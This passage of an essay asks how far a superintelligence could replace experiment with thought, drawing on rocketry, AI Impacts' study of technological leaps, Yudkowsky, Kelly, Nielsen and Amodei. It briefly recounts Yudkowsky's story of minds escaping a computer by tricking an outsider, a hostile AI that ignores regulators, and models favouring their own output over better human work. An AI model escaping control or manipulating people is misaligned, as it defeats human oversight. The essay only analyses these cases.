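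The political limit may soon loosen. In *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA proposes to replace the ban with a limit on the pressure of the boom at ground level. Huxiu gives the limit as 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with 1.94 for Concorde's boom. A pilot can meet it by flying high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels about 15 per cent faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so the shock wave bends upwards as it descends, and if the aircraft is slow enough, the wave never reaches the ground. *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft* (Rowe, 2026) reports that NASA is testing another solution, an aircraft that makes only a quiet "sonic thump".

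Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, has demonstrated the high-altitude method with a small test aircraft. Its planned airliner, Overture, would cruise at 1.7 times the speed of sound, too fast for the method to work, so it would have to slow down over land. The company hoped to deliver Overture in 2029, but the head of United Airlines has said, "It's not going to happen in '29" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Boom first ran the core of the airliner's engine in November 2026. It also intends to sell the core in turbines that power AI data centres (Kardoudi, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026).

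A much better designer could probably make a supersonic airliner quieter and more fuel-efficient than Concorde, but it would still produce shock waves, and many passengers would still rather have a cheap ticket than reach New York four hours sooner.

### The rocket equation

Leaving the atmosphere removes most drag. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, estimates that an early intercontinental missile could cover the distance from Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes. But a rocket in space has no air to push against, so it must carry everything it throws backwards and accelerate the fuel it will burn later.

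Suppose a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm at exhaust speed vₑ. Momentum balances, so the rocket gains a speed of vₑ · dm/m. The same kilogram of exhaust gives a bigger gain late in the flight, when the rocket is lighter. Adding up all the small gains gives

Δv = vₑ · ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv ("delta-v") is the total change in speed, m₀ is the starting mass and m₁ is the final mass. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published this equation in 1903, more than fifty years before anything reached orbit.

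A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second, and a rocket loses about another 1.6 to gravity and air on the way up, so it needs a Δv of about 9.4. Take an exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometres per second, which is typical of an engine that burns kerosene and liquid oxygen. Then

m₀/m₁ = e^(9.4/3.5) = e^2.69 ≈ 15

Fewer than 7 of every 100 tonnes on the launch pad reach orbit, including the tanks, engines and cargo. Doubling the required change in velocity (Δv) would square the ratio of launch mass to mass reaching orbit, from more than 14 to more than 200.

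Designers cannot change the logarithm in the rocket equation, but they can get more cargo to orbit by dividing the rocket into stages. Suppose that tanks and engines make up 8 per cent of the launch mass. A single-stage rocket can bring less than 7 per cent of its launch mass to orbit, so it cannot carry any cargo there. Suppose instead that the rocket has two stages, each supplying half the Δv. Each stage burns until 26 per cent of its starting mass is left, then drops its empty tanks and engines, which are 8 per cent, leaving 18 per cent to go on. After two stages, 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3 per cent, of the launch mass is cargo. The improvement comes from a better arrangement of the same fuel and metal.

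Better fuel helps too, but chemistry limits the gain. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, which lowers the required mass ratio to about 8, and no practical chemical fuel does much better. A nuclear reactor that heats hydrogen could roughly double the exhaust speed and bring the ratio below 3. American engineers ran such engines on the ground in the 1960s, but nobody has launched one, partly because reactors are heavy and partly because people fear a crash. Like Shannon's limit on telephone lines, the chemical limit is firm for one kind of system, and engineers can exceed it only by building another kind.

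### Reusable rockets as a test

The rocket equation limits how much a rocket can carry, but has little bearing on what a launch should cost. Fuel for the Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, costs a few hundred thousand dollars, less than 1 per cent of the price of a launch. Until 2015, every company that put satellites into orbit threw away its most expensive hardware on each flight. The Space Shuttle flew repeatedly, but repairs between flights made it more expensive than the rockets it was supposed to replace.

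SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and first reused one in 2017. Some boosters have since flown more than thirty times. The rocket equation still applies, so saving fuel for the landing reduces the cargo the rocket can carry by perhaps a fifth, but the company gets the booster back.

Some of this clearly came from better thinking. A nearly empty booster can't hover, because even one engine at its lowest setting pushes harder than the booster weighs. It must therefore reach zero speed at the moment it touches the deck. In 2007 Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a way to rewrite the problem of landing with the least fuel so that a small computer could reliably solve it during the descent. One of their colleagues, Lars Blackmore, later led the work on Falcon 9's landings. The mathematics didn't depend on any new fact about nature,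 and a better mind could have produced it decades earlier, although using it would have had to wait for the computers.

SpaceX also experimented cleverly, by practising landings with boosters that had just launched satellites for paying customers. Each booster would otherwise have fallen into the sea, so a crash cost little extra. The engineers still needed the crashes, and they had several before the first successful landing.

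The effect of reuse on launch prices is less clear than enthusiasts suggest. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, estimated in 2018 that sending a kilogram to low orbit cost about $54,500 on the Shuttle and $2,700 on Falcon 9. But he based the second figure on a price SpaceX charged for new rockets, so most of the saving came from cheaper manufacture, and the advertised price hardly fell once boosters began to fly again. The number of SpaceX launches, which rose from 8 in 2016 to more than 130 in 2024, is a better sign of what reuse achieved.

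So a cleverer designer could greatly ease the economic limit without changing the physical one. This supports those who expect much from superintelligence, because experts had for decades treated throwaway rockets as unavoidable. It also suggests that such gains can be slow, since SpaceX took 13 years from its founding to its first landing.

### How AI Impacts measures a leap

The 1919 flight looks sudden on a chart, and so does the Atlantic telegraph. To find out how common such leaps are, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, examined the history of 37 technological trends (38 in its final tables). It calls a leap a discontinuity and sizes it by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived all at once:

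size = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the last value

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The same calculation applies to Alcock and Brown's transatlantic flight. The liner speed record rose from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, the 80 knots that their bomber added would have taken about 361 years. The increase took 10 years, which put it 351 years ahead of the earlier trend, the figure AI Impacts gives.

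A leap of at least 100 years counts as large, and one of 10 to 100 years as moderate. A leap also counts as robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. Ten events produced leaps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Year | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | About 8,500 |
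| First Atlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
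| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Passenger speed had six other leaps of more than ten years, none of them robust. One, of 1,465 years, was Columbus's second voyage, which was much quicker than his first. AI Impacts thinks this was because his crew had learned from experience and now knew where they were going. Concorde counts as 19 years ahead of its trend.

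The sizes of these leaps depend heavily on the shape the researchers assume for the earlier trend. They treated the liner record as a straight line. If they had assumed that it grew by a constant percentage each year, the 1919 flight would be about 100 years ahead of the trend instead of 351, and the 1858 cable about 200 instead of 2,085. The assumed shape matters even more for the *Great Eastern*. Warships had been growing in size at an increasing rate, and a curve that follows this acceleration cuts the ship's lead from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

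### What counts as a leap depends on the measure

In 1919 aeroplanes gained the range to cross the Atlantic, but their top speed, which had been rising since 1903, did not jump. As Grace explains, the first Wright aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best liner in 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. Its successors improved for 16 years without appearing in the Atlantic record, so when one could cross the ocean, all of that improvement entered the record at once.

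The missile crossed a similar threshold. An unpowered object has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile to do so was bound to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this.

The telegraph was a leap only for short messages. AI Impacts timed a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary length, and at the 1858 cable's speed anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Similarly, nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as TNT for their weight, but AI Impacts finds no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper.

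Measuring leaps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. If something doubles every two years, a hundred-year leap means improving it by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, at once. Google DeepMind's researchers estimate that the effective computing power behind AI grows tenfold a year. If a new idea multiplied it by a thousand overnight, AI Impacts' method would record that enormous change as a leap of only three years, too small to report. The absence of leaps by this measure is therefore poor evidence that AI can't change abruptly.

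### Leaps that changed little

Several of the ten events had small effects. The 1858 cable failed within weeks, and traders again had to wait for news by steamship. The Paris Gun hit Paris from 120 kilometres away, and its shells rose about 42 kilometres into the air, when the previous record was about 17. But the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly and the gunners couldn't aim at anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that armies could have built such a gun earlier but hadn't thought it worthwhile. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money until its owners sold it to lay cable.

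Important inventions can also arrive without a sudden leap in the measured trend. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which doctors were already treating with an unpleasant but effective drug. The printing press caused no robust leap in the number of books, but it sped up growth. European book production had been doubling every 104 years before the press, and was doubling every 43 years soon after.

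Most of the ten would not have looked like magic, either. In 1913 the *Daily Mail* offered its prize for a flight across the Atlantic, six years before anyone won it, and by 1858 telegraphs had been running on land for two decades. The pyramid, the ship, the gun and the bridge were much larger versions of familiar things. Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor depended on facts about matter that an expert fifty years earlier could not have known. Of these two, only nuclear weapons gave anyone a great deal of power.

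### How common, and why?

Of the trends, 32 per cent had at least one large, robust leap. On average, each trend had about one such leap per thousand years, and these leaps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress. Grace concluded that such leaps are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

These figures come from a search that focused on areas where leaps seemed likely, so they don't give the odds for a technology picked at random. AI Impacts wanted to know how easily it could find leaps and what circumstances produce them. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group gathered about ninety suggestions from friends, online searches and the public, to whom it offered a reward for good cases, and kept those for which it could find data. It calls its figures a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends leap. The true rate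 could also be higher, because the researchers studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed leaps outside them.

Technology sometimes advances in sudden leaps, but predicting a hundred-year leap in a particular technology in a particular year requires strong, specific reasons. A leap in at least one technology is less unusual, because there are thousands of them. The record comes entirely from human inventors, so it can serve as a starting point for forecasts about superintelligence but can't show how often a much better mind would produce leaps.

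A leap seems to be a sign that faster progress will follow. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a leap. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She describes this link as a quick observation that somebody should check.

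The study doesn't establish what causes leaps. Grace leaves for future work the question of whether they come from insight more than from "turning known cranks of progress", and the study doesn't measure how much thought each leap took. The individual cases differ. The *Great Eastern* seems to have existed mainly because Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted a ship that big. Nuclear weapons needed a new discovery in physics and about $23 billion in 2018 money. Theory hindered the leap in superconductors. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, until Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller tried an unlikely ceramic in 1986. Within a year or so, other researchers had a related ceramic superconducting at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

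The George Washington Bridge is the best example of what theory can achieve. Its designer, Othmar Ammann, relied on a new and unconfirmed calculation that a long deck needs less stiffening because its own weight helps to steady it. He made the deck about 350 times as long as it was thick, when 60 times was usual, and nearly doubled the record span. Leon Moisseiff, who had advised him, used the same theory for a much lighter and narrower bridge at Tacoma Narrows in Washington State. That bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed in November, after a wind of about 40 miles an hour set the deck twisting, a motion the theory had left out.

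## When can thinking take the place of experiment?

Scale models were enough to discover that the deck of the Tacoma Narrows bridge could twist. The deck bounced so badly in the wind that F. B. Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, built models of the bridge and tested them in a wind tunnel. The models could also twist, and he thought that the same motion would destroy the real bridge. He completed these tests on 2 November 1940, five days before the collapse, and had two remedies to propose.

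A better thinker might have managed without testing models of the bridge. Aircraft engineers already knew that air flowing past a wing can make it flutter until it breaks, and a bridge deck is a bit like a wing. But they would have had to guess which of many neglected effects mattered, and testing a model was a cheap way to find out. People disagree about how often a superintelligence could skip such tests.

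### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, which also makes an argument, imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one every second. The changes encode a picture of about 4.2 million bits, which takes seven weeks to arrive. The next picture comes ten years later. From the fifth picture on, physicists can predict almost exactly how each one will look, because they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The senders think far more slowly than humans do, so hardly any time has passed for them.

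Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence looking at our world would be like these humans. If it watched a falling apple through a webcam, he says, it would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

His argument is about information. An ideal reasoner would consider every theory that a computer could simulate. It would favour simple ones, as the Legg–Hutter score does, by giving a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L). On average, one bit of evidence rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities. If the program for a theory of gravity takes 1,000 bytes, then about 8,000 bits of evidence could in principle be enough to identify it. One uncompressed frame from a cheap webcam contains about 7.4 million bits (640 × 480 × 24).

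Few of those bits have anything to do with gravity, however, and almost none can separate Newton from Einstein. By Bayes's rule,

P(Einstein | video) / P(Newton | video) = P(Einstein) / P(Newton) × P(video | Einstein) / P(video | Newton)

The last fraction compares how strongly each theory predicts what the camera recorded. At the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by about one part in a billion. An apple falls about 2 centimetres in three frames, so the predicted positions differ by less than the width of an atom. The fraction is therefore almost exactly 1, and the reasoner's odds stay where they started, even after a thousand more falling apples.

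The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, made a broader objection in 2023. Newton's law holds that all masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows them moving side by side without drawing together. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple attracts it. From the video alone, the ground might just pull on things, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. The early evidence for general relativity came from Mercury, whose orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and from starlight that bends as it passes the Sun. The essay included pictures of an apple and some grass, which titotal then revealed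 were computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

Yudkowsky can reply that he claimed only that the machine would *consider* general relativity. The spaceship example even supports his claim, because Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration. An ideal reasoner probably could list Einstein's theory among the candidates. But it would need other observations to know that the theory was true, and without them it could not safely build anything that depended on which candidate was right.

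The end of the story also makes a weaker case for pure thought than the beginning does. The humans escape from the senders' computer by reading the senders' physics papers and tricking someone into mixing vials that laboratories have posted to him. Even after half a billion years of thinking, they still rely on other people's experiments and equipment. A real superintelligence would start with a similar advantage, because it could read the whole scientific literature. titotal agrees that no real system would be confined to a few frames of video.

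How much data a reasoner needs depends heavily on what it already knows. *Think Twice* (2013), an essay defending Yudkowsky's side, cites an experiment in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, which holds about 168 bits. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like, and the same 42 pixels could not have shown them what a stranger looked like.

### Thinkism

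Kelly took the opposite extreme, also in 2008, in *Thinkism*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He quotes a forecast in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins from laboratories by e-mail and has working nanotechnology two days later. He predicts that "not much" will happen the day after a superintelligence arrives. He thinks such stories confuse intelligence with work. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything published about them. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulating the cell doesn't avoid the delay, since someone has to check the simulation against real cells. Kelly was still arguing this in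 2017, when he listed the belief that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions that he said lacked evidence.

He underestimates what reading and calculation can do. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron led him to predict antimatter, which Carl Anderson found four years later in cosmic rays, without a collider. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while others described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb in the cold. Neither group of papers cited the other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients. There must be many more such connections, and a machine that had read everything would be well placed to find them. But Anderson's photographs and the fish oil trial were still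 needed to test the predictions.

*Think Twice* answers Kelly's point about time by arguing that researchers can run experiments faster, learn more from each, run many at once and choose better ones. The essay describes a machine that runs 1,536 chemical tests together, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. It also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

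These methods save different parts of the time. Suppose that a project needs r rounds of testing, one after another, and that each round takes a time a for thinking and a time b for the test itself. The total is

T = r × (a + b)

Faster thinking shortens only the time spent thinking in each round of experiments. Better thinking can reduce the number of rounds, and so can parallel tests, if the researchers know enough to plan them together. For example, in a search for a drug that lengthens the lives of mice, each test would take about two and a half years because mice live that long. Ten rounds with six months of thinking in each would take 30 years. Instant thinking would reduce this to 25 years. If good planning and many parallel tests also reduced the ten rounds to three, the search would take seven and a half years.

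Researchers would save the most time by not waiting for the mice to die. If a blood test could show within a month whether a drug slowed ageing, three rounds would take three months. But researchers would have to know that the test was reliable, and medicine has a bad history with such shortcuts. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs were dying at more than twice the rate of patients taking a placebo. A cleverer doctor with the same facts might well have prescribed the same drugs.

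### Nielsen's barriers

To tell in advance which discoveries will need experiments, Nielsen separates three barriers to discovery. One is intellectual, because some answers are hard to find even for a far better mind. Anyone can check many proofs and designs once they exist, but finding them may take an enormous search. Another barrier is resources, because some discoveries need expensive equipment. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very clever and still had to build a huge accelerator, although their cleverness improved the detectors and probably lowered the cost. Nielsen is amused by the idea of a hedge fund whose profits would pay for the next accelerator, which would turn intelligence into resources.

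Even a mind with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power would need to experiment. It might deduce that DNA was a possible molecule, but not that human beings are made with it, because that depends on how life happened to begin and evolve on this planet. Nielsen calls such facts contingent, and the answers to most questions in medicine, psychology and climate science depend on them. He expects a superintelligence to get very far by thinking where an accurate theory already exists and someone has recorded the relevant contingent facts.

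The history of nuclear weapons fits this rule fairly well. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing a complete one, because the Manhattan Project's physicists had measured how uranium behaves and the mechanism was simple. They did not trust their calculations for the plutonium bomb, in which explosives had to squeeze a ball of metal evenly from all sides, so they tested it first in New Mexico. In 1954 their successors expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll to release as much energy as about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released the equivalent of 15 million. As Nielsen recalls, the designers had overlooked a crucial reaction. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would do nothing.

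Nielsen once wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have thought its way to nuclear weapons. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that it could at least have suspected them by looking at the Sun. A Sun made of burning coal would last only about 5,000 years, so something much more powerful must keep it hot. Nielsen accepts this as an example of how much a good mind can infer from little evidence. But there was a rival explanation, since William Thomson later calculated that the Sun could have shone for 20 million years or more just by shrinking under its own weight. A superintelligence in 1800 would have had good reason to look for a new source of energy, but no way to know that it could be found in uranium.

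Public-key cryptography is Nielsen's example of a discovery that needed no new facts. It lets two people agree on a secret while an eavesdropper hears every word. In the version that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, the two first agree openly on a prime number, say 23, and a base, say 5. Alice secretly picks 6, works out 5⁶, divides by 23 and announces the remainder, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and announces 19. Alice then raises Bob's 19 to the power of 6, Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of 15, and after dividing by 23 both have a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. The eavesdropper has heard 23, 5, 8 and 19, but has to work out Alice's 6 or Bob's 15 to get the secret. Nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to do this when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

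Mathematicians in 1801 knew all the arithmetic in this scheme. They had no computers and little reason to want the scheme, but a mind looking for useful consequences of number theory could have found it then.

Even when a theory is accurate, its consequences may be too hard to work out. Physicists have studied water from first principles for decades, but Nielsen wrote in 2023 that, as far as he knew, they still could not derive the equations of its flow from the quantum theory of its molecules. He expects that existing theories imply many phenomena no one has yet discovered, and that a superintelligence would eventually find a good number of them. He is probably right, and this is the best reason to expect surprises from thought alone. It is much harder to say how many of them would be useful.

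### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei puts the same problem in economic terms, as the marginal return to intelligence, which is the extra progress that a bit more intelligence brings while everything else stays the same. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he compares intelligence to an air force's pilots, who are no use without planes. He names five things that can lower the return: the slow pace of cells, animals and machines; missing data; systems too complex or chaotic to predict; human laws and habits; and the laws of physics. He expects intelligent systems to find ways around most of these in time, but not around the laws of physics.

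He is still very optimistic about biology, where he thinks AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. One of his reasons is that scientists often have what they need for a discovery long before they make it. Microbiologists had known about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes.

The economist Benjamin Jones turned marginal returns into an equation in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks, of which machines can do a share γ, and do them C times as cost-effectively as people. In the strictest case of his model, extra work on one task cannot make up for too little on another. A laboratory with a fixed budget then progresses faster by a factor of

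S = 1 / ((1 − γ) + γ/C)

| Share of tasks that machines can do | C = 10 | C = 1,000 | No limit on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

Once a laboratory's machines do 90 per cent of the tasks a thousand times as well as people, improving them further gains it almost nothing, because it now spends nearly all its money on the other 10 per cent. It would gain far more from machines that could do some of those remaining tasks. The equation gives Amodei's tenfold forecast if the share is 90 per cent and the machines' ability is unlimited. But if the bottlenecks are milder, so that work on one task can partly make up for a lack of work on another (θ = −1 in Jones's notation), the limit for the same share is 100 times. Nobody has measured how severe the bottlenecks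 are in most fields, so we can use the equation to see what a forecast depends on, but not to make one.

Many people think Amodei underestimates what superintelligence could do. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, an April 2026 LessWrong post by RobertM, argues that Amodei probably doubts any mind could build advanced nanotechnology in much less than a couple of decades. Amodei had told an interviewer that he doubted whether a "Machine God" would be much more effective at problems in biology than 100 million geniuses, since at some point "you just have to try things". One reader of the post called this extremely overconfident, arguing that nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from existing data and that it would be an odd coincidence if the returns to intelligence ran out close to the human level. Another pointed out that people differ greatly in ability,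 although they all think with three pounds of tissue and about 20 watts.

The objection works well against any general claim that intelligence beyond that of human geniuses would add little. Chess programs kept improving long after they had beaten every human, and Amodei himself says that the ceiling in chess is extremely high. The objection works less well for medicine. A five-year drug trial takes five years for reasons unrelated to human intelligence, so the gains there could level off near the level of human geniuses without any coincidence. The critics can reasonably hope for fewer trials, but nobody knows how few would be enough.

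Amodei's ceiling also comes partly from his choice to forecast machines that work within human society and obey its laws. In the same interview, he allowed that an AI that did not have to care about humans might go to Mars and fill it with automated factories. His forecast is therefore a poor guide to what a hostile system could do, because such a system would not wait for a regulator's approval.

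### Where checking is cheap

If Nielsen's rule is right, AI should have advanced fastest where theory is complete and no observation is needed. Mathematics is the purest case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) describes how he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The result follows from well-known axioms, but nobody had managed to prove it in the 167 years since it was conjectured.

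A system that can check its ideas quickly can make many wrong guesses and still find a right one. Suppose one in a million of its ideas is right. If a computer can check each idea in a second, the first success will take about twelve days on average. If each check takes a month in a single laboratory, it will take about 83,000 years. Quick checks also let developers train a system on millions of its own attempts, rewarding those that succeed.

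*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a mathematical limit on unchecked guessing. Let f(s) be the probability that a language model gives to a statement s that is absent from its training data. The model's total expected weight on unseen truths is

Σ f(s) · P(s is true | data)

Since the values of f(s) add up to at most 1, this sum can't exceed the largest value of P(s is true | data). If the data leave every unseen statement very unlikely, the guesses will rarely be right, however they are spread. This is close to a formal version of Nielsen's point about contingent facts. Unseen statements in mathematics aren't all unlikely, because a theorem that follows from the axioms is certain once someone has done the reasoning, even if it has never appeared in print.

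A mathematical discovery can also give its owner power. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld the methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

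Most cryptography is safe only as long as nobody finds a quick way to do a certain calculation. An attacker who finds one needs no factory or clinical trial, and can check the method on his own keys. A single idea could take him nearly all the way from discovery to use, which makes cryptography the best evidence so far that thought alone can produce something dangerous.

At least one recent success in cryptography depended mainly on having the chips, rather than on new ideas. In September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit challenge number, the longest of its kind that anyone had publicly factored. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), AI agents adapted existing software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Claude did save a great deal of skilled work.

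### What AlphaFold had to be given

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems at first to support thinkism. In 2008, Kelly mocked a forecast that a machine would solve protein folding in hours. AlphaFold now predicts in minutes or hours many shapes that might once have taken a doctoral student years to measure. Kohli (2026), who leads science research at the company, counts predicting protein shapes among the "root node" problems, whose solution makes it possible to work on many others.

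But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public database since 1971. Measuring them again would cost about $17 billion, at roughly $100,000 each. AlphaFold also uses the genetic sequences of related proteins in many species. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one tends to go with a matching mutation in the other, so parts that change together are probably close together. AlphaFold could replace a great many further measurements because it had both the laboratory data and these sequences, which in effect record the results of experiments in evolution.

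This is typical of cases where someone has already recorded the contingent facts. It also suggests that other fields could move faster if researchers collected large, consistent sets of measurements before anyone knew exactly how they would be used. But knowing a protein's shape is not enough to determine whether a drug that binds to it will cure anyone.

Kohli's other main example, GNoME, applied a similar approach to crystals. It predicted 2.2 million new ones, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to make. When the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample in 2024, they found little evidence that the compounds were both new and useful. GNoME could estimate a crystal's stability but was not designed to predict its uses.

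### Open-ended work and missing practice

AI systems do worse when nobody can check the answer quickly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two versions of Claude matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call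 the difference between checkable and open-ended tasks a "growing chasm".

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, attributes the gap to a lack of practice. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) Programmers left behind an enormous record of programs, so a model that learns to predict the record is learning to program. For most other work, the record consists of descriptions and advice. Reed thinks that using business books to train a model to run a company is like training a chess program on commentary without any games. The ability to learn more from each example wouldn't help such a model, because it has no examples to learn from.

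Reed doesn't think AI companies can get round this with simulations. They would have to know what success looks like, and often they don't. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Some of the information also doesn't exist yet, because customers and voters reveal what they want only when someone offers them a choice. Reed spends weeks preparing for a twelve-hour board game, and his plans are useless within about five minutes. He expects much the same to happen to a superintelligence that has improved itself inside an isolated data centre when it comes out.

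This is a good argument against one forecast, in which a company automates its AI research in isolation and produces a machine that is superhuman at everything. But AI companies are not isolated. More than a billion people already use their systems, and every conversation about a failed negotiation or a broken pump could become practice data, if the users and the law allow it.

Reed also concludes too quickly that having no examples of a task means having no relevant data. In July 1969, Apollo 11 landed a crew on the Moon on the first attempt. The astronauts had trained in simulators, which were good because engineers understood gravity and rocket engines well. Earlier crews had also rehearsed every part of the flight except the landing. By Nielsen's rule, simulated practice should work for landing spacecraft but fail for winning elections, because there is no accurate theory of voters. Most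 of Reed's examples are more like elections in this respect.

Reed considers the reply that a machine could learn on the job, as intelligent people do in unfamiliar places. He doubts that anyone could develop this ability without a varied set of real problems to test it on. That may be so, but a company could collect varied problems without collecting all of them, and a system that had learned how to learn from a thousand kinds of work might need very little practice at the next. That is an empirical question, and so far the evidence from Epoch AI supports Reed's view.

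A different explanation for the gap is that language models cannot form truly new hypotheses. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports the researcher Tom Zahavy's argument for this. He grants that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and that it could choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms. But he thinks it cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. If Zahavy is right, Yudkowsky's machine would fail at the step Yudkowsky treats as easy, although the limit would apply to language models and not to every possible mind.

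A direct test would have to use answers that aren't in the model's training data. ARIA (2026), the British government's agency for speculative research, has explored one way to do this. Its researchers make up hidden rules and imaginary instruments, and the model has to discover the rules by designing experiments with those instruments. Because the researchers control the whole imaginary world, they could also compare the number of experiments a model uses with the fewest that would have been enough.

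## What could no amount of intelligence predict or compute?

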